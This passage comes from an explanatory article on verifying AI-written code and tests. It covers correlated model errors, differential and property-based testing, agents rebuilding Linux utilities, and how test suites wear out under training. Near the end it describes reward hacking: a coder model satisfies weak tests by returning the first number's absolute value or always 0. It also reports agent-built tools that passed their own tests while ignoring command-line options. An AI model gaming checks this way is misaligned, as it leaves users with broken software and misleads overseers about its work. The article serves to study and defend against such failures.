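| Withheld tests | whoever wrote them | code that fits only the visible tests | writing new ones as the old ones wear out |
| Another implementation | its programmers | wrong outputs on any input both programs accept | finding one, and settling disagreements |
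| General properties | the task description, or mathematics | faults on inputs nobody thought of | finding properties that are true and strong enough |
| Tests by a different model | that model's training | slips and habits peculiar to the first model | little, apart from misplaced confidence |
| Real use | users and other software | missing features | time, and harm from the failures |

A person who checks the tests' expected results won't notice that a feature is missing if no test covers it. Users will notice the missing feature, but they may overlook a slightly wrong number.

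### Checking a sample by hand

Suppose a tester has written 10,000 tests. A person picks 100 at random, works out each expected result from the task description, and finds 20 wrong. The estimated error rate is 20%, with a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04.

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 12% to 28%. Checking 400 tests would halve its width. Even if a check of 100 tests found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

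An error rate of 20% would be lower than some recently measured rates. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reports that 35% to 51% of the tests a Gemma model wrote for one benchmark were valid, as were 54% to 73% of the tests CodeQwen3 wrote for another.

The overall rate combines wrong tests that fail every program with the more harmful ones that a faulty program passes, so the checker should also run the wrong tests on the current code. If the code passes five of the 20, the estimated rate of harmful tests is 5%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 11%. Sampling only from tests that the code passes would find more harmful tests for the same effort.

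The estimate applies only to the tester that wrote those tests. Further training may lead it to choose harder inputs or copy more results from the code, so the sampling has to be repeated. Small samples can miss a gradual rise in wrong tests. If a later sample of 100 contains 30 wrong tests, the estimated rise is 10 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 22. With 400 tests in each sample, the same rise would be clear.

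A much smaller trusted set can do a narrower job, as ZeroCoder's ten labelled tasks did in tuning its selector.

### What a second model's agreement is worth

A second model could check all 10,000 tests cheaply. Suppose each model gets the expected result wrong on 20% of inputs, and two unrelated mistakes match a quarter of the time. If the errors are independent, both models are right on 64% of inputs (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4%, including 1% where they give the same wrong answer.

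Now suppose half of each model's errors come from misreadings they share. The two models then give the same wrong answer on 10% of inputs. On the other 90%, each independently makes a mistake one time in nine, which keeps its total error rate at 20%.

| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 71.1% |
| Same wrong answer | 1% | 10.3% |
| Different answers | 35% | 18.6% |
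| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.5% | 12.6% |

Keeping only the tests on which the models agree cuts the error rate from 20% to 1.5% in the first case, but only to 12.6% in the second. To someone who doesn't have the right answers, the second case looks better, because the models agree on 81% of inputs instead of 65%. A person could tell the two apart by checking 100 of the agreed tests, which should contain one or two errors in the first case and about 13 in the second.

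### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added 7.6.

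More accurate models also agreed with each other more often when they were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong options are easy to choose by mistake, for people as well as models. The reason hardly matters for checking tests, because the check misses a shared wrong answer either way.

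The evidence from code is less clear about capability. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. About 66% of pairs of programs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from different models, and 24% when all five came from one model. Varying the prompts made almost no difference, so rewording the prompt for the same model is a poor substitute for an outside check.

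Here, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies measure different things, which may explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same input, even if the outputs differed. Nogueira and colleagues also excluded programs that failed basic tests, and none of their models was among the largest available. These results don't justify assuming that a more capable second model's mistakes will be either more or less independent.

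Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using agents instead of students. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Programs written in different languages, and by agents from different companies, failed on the same inputs. Many programs computed the circle passing through three points when they needed the smallest circle enclosing them, which can be smaller.

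Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that voting is useful, but a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387 average. The others averaged about 173. No group of three failed more than 419 times, and the average of 131 is almost exactly what it would be if every failing group failed on the same 419 inputs. Voting therefore seems to have removed the mistakes of individual programs but not the one that several programs shared.

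### Another implementation on the same inputs

Differential testing runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so nobody has to work out the expected results beforehand. If a company had an older, working version of f, it could run both versions on thousands of random lists. For [-5, 2], the old version would return 5 and the faulty one 2, and someone would investigate. But the second implementation has to be written independently of the first. If a model had produced it by translating the faulty code into another language, both would return 2.

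*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a training pipeline in which the model writes only programs that generate test inputs, and trusted human solutions supply the outputs. The pipeline keeps an output only when the human solutions reach a consensus, and removes ambiguous problems.

Reference programs can contain mistakes too. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) ran the 164 standard solutions supplied with HumanEval against a much larger set of tests, and 21 failed. A program may also disagree with the reference because of the task description. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, some programs measured an angle differently from the reference. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the task's rule for comparing rounded numbers sometimes made their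 answers differ.

A reference program corrects expected results but doesn't make a tester choose useful inputs. In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, Liang (2026) trained a tester with audited reference programs and a fixed bank of faulty ones. Removing the rewards for exposing the faulty programs made the expected results more accurate, but the rate at which inputs exposed faults fell to 21.6%. Liang attributes most of the accuracy gain to the tester choosing easier inputs, because it was not much better at predicting outputs for the same inputs.

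### Properties that hold for every input

A property-based test states a rule that every valid input must satisfy, and a program generates inputs to look for a violation. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, uses rules that relate two runs of the same program. Reordering a list must not change its largest absolute value, and neither must flipping every sign. The second rule looks like this in Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing:

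```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_flipping_signs(numbers):
    assert f(numbers) == f([-n for n in numbers])
```

By default, Hypothesis tries 100 lists and then reduces any failing one to a simpler example. The program that returns the ordinary maximum gives 2 for [-5, 2] and 5 for [5, -2]. These results differ, so the program breaks the rule, even though the test doesn't include the right answer. The simplest failing list is probably [1], where the two results are 1 and -1.

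| Program | Reordering the list | Flipping every sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | passes | passes |
| Ordinary maximum | passes | fails |
| Absolute value of the first number | fails | passes |
| Always returns 0 | passes | passes |
| Sum of the absolute values | passes | passes |

The last two programs show that true properties can still be too weak. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program that drops items. Its output is still in order, so a test must also check that no items are missing.

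A property, like a specification, can repeat a misreading of the task. For example, a model that takes f to be the ordinary maximum won't propose flipping the signs. In some fields, mathematics provides safer rules. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that optimisation theory supplies many provable relations, whose truth doesn't depend on a model's guess.

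Tanaka and colleagues compared property tests with ordinary example tests, both written by Claude Sonnet 4, on 16 of the faulty HumanEval solutions. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13. The researchers discarded 7 of 146 property tests and 48 of 468 example tests as defective, which suggests properties may be easier to get right, but the sample is small. The property tests missed one of the faults because they generated only numbers of at least 1, while the program failed at zero and below.

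### Using properties to repair code

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback*, used properties to repair generated programs:

1. A tester model writes properties for the task and discards any that contradict the task's public tests.
2. It generates inputs and runs the program on them.
3. If the program breaks a property, the coder receives the shortest failing input and tries again, up to five times.

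With a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this raised the LiveCodeBench score from 64.4% to 76.5%, compared with 73.6% for the best rival method in the main comparison. Before repairs, 25.3% of programs ran normally but gave wrong answers. The properties flagged about half of these without lowering the share of programs that passed.

He et al. argue that properties break a "cycle of self-deception" because checking an answer is easier than producing one. On 100 problems, the model's programs were right 63% of the time and its checks 87%, compared with 32.4% and 76.5% on the hardest third. But using a different model as the tester didn't help. The LiveCodeBench score was 76.1% with one alternative and 74.9% with another. These models may have shared the coder's misreadings or may have been weaker testers. The public tests also provided outside evidence throughout, so the experiment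 doesn't show what the properties would achieve alone.

Naziri and colleagues provide larger-scale evidence that models can write useful properties. An agent tested ten established programs, including PostgreSQL and the GCC compiler, and took 78% of its properties from the programs' documentation. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated recent reports by other people. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected three, and the rest await an answer. Most of the bugs caused wrong results. Tools built to find crashes found more of them in the compilers than the agent did, but none of the same ones.

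This agent tested software it hadn't written, with documentation that other people had checked and used for years. New code may have no such documentation. False alarms are also common. In an earlier evaluation of the same agent design, its creators reviewed 50 reported failures and judged 28 to be real bugs.

### Building real software

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, September 2026) describes how agents rebuilt ten Linux utilities from their manuals. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and could not look at or run the originals. They turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests, then wrote the code. Fresh agents audited the result and sent it back for repair until they found nothing more to correct.

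One of the utilities was `make`, which developers use to compile large projects. The new version passed all the agent-written tests and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers then used it to build the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL, SQLite and FFmpeg. These builds exposed several missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

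The new version of less, a program for reading text files, had a similar problem. It accepted eleven command-line options but never used them. The problem remained after four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

The agents' tests and code came from the same manuals and the same model. The software packages came from people who relied on make for their own purposes, so the packages used combinations of features the agents hadn't tested. Outside tests were not always enough. In grep, a search tool, one missing option also got past the original project's test suite.

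Real use was an unusually good test for make because failed builds are easy to notice and there were many projects to try. But a new program may have no users yet, and wrong answers can go unnoticed in use. If f feeds a chart that nobody examines closely, it could return 2 instead of 5 for years.

### When training uses the anchor

Suppose a coder writes 100 programs, 50 of them correct, and a withheld test suite passes all the correct ones and rejects 45 of the wrong ones. Of the 55 that pass, 91% are correct, so passing is good evidence that a program is correct. If the suite then becomes the reward, training makes the rejected programs rarer. Suppose training continues until every program passes, and the ratio of correct to wrong programs among those that pass stays the same. The coder's programs are now 91% correct, up from 50%, but the suite can't detect any of the remaining mistakes.

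The result is worse if the wrong programs are easier to write. For example, if every test puts the number furthest from zero first, the coder can earn the full reward by returning the absolute value of the first number. Fresh inputs make answers harder to memorise, but they don't fix a weak rule. A coder rewarded only for satisfying the reordering and sign-flipping properties could satisfy both by always returning 0.

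An anchor can also become less reliable without entering the reward, if researchers use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose they compare 20 versions, each of which truly solves 50% of tasks, on 100 withheld tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59% by luck alone. On new tasks, that version's expected score is still 50%.

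Researchers can slow this wear by using separate sets of tests for training, for choosing between versions and for a single final evaluation. Shafique and colleagues planned to judge their finished programs with fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs and looks for crashes or hangs, so they similarly barred their agents from using it during development.

Tests that have influenced training can be moved into the training set, while people write replacements from new bug reports or new tasks. If the model scores lower on the replacements, either it had adapted to the old tests or the new ones are harder. Running an older, frozen model on both sets helps distinguish these explanations, because harder tests should lower its score as well.
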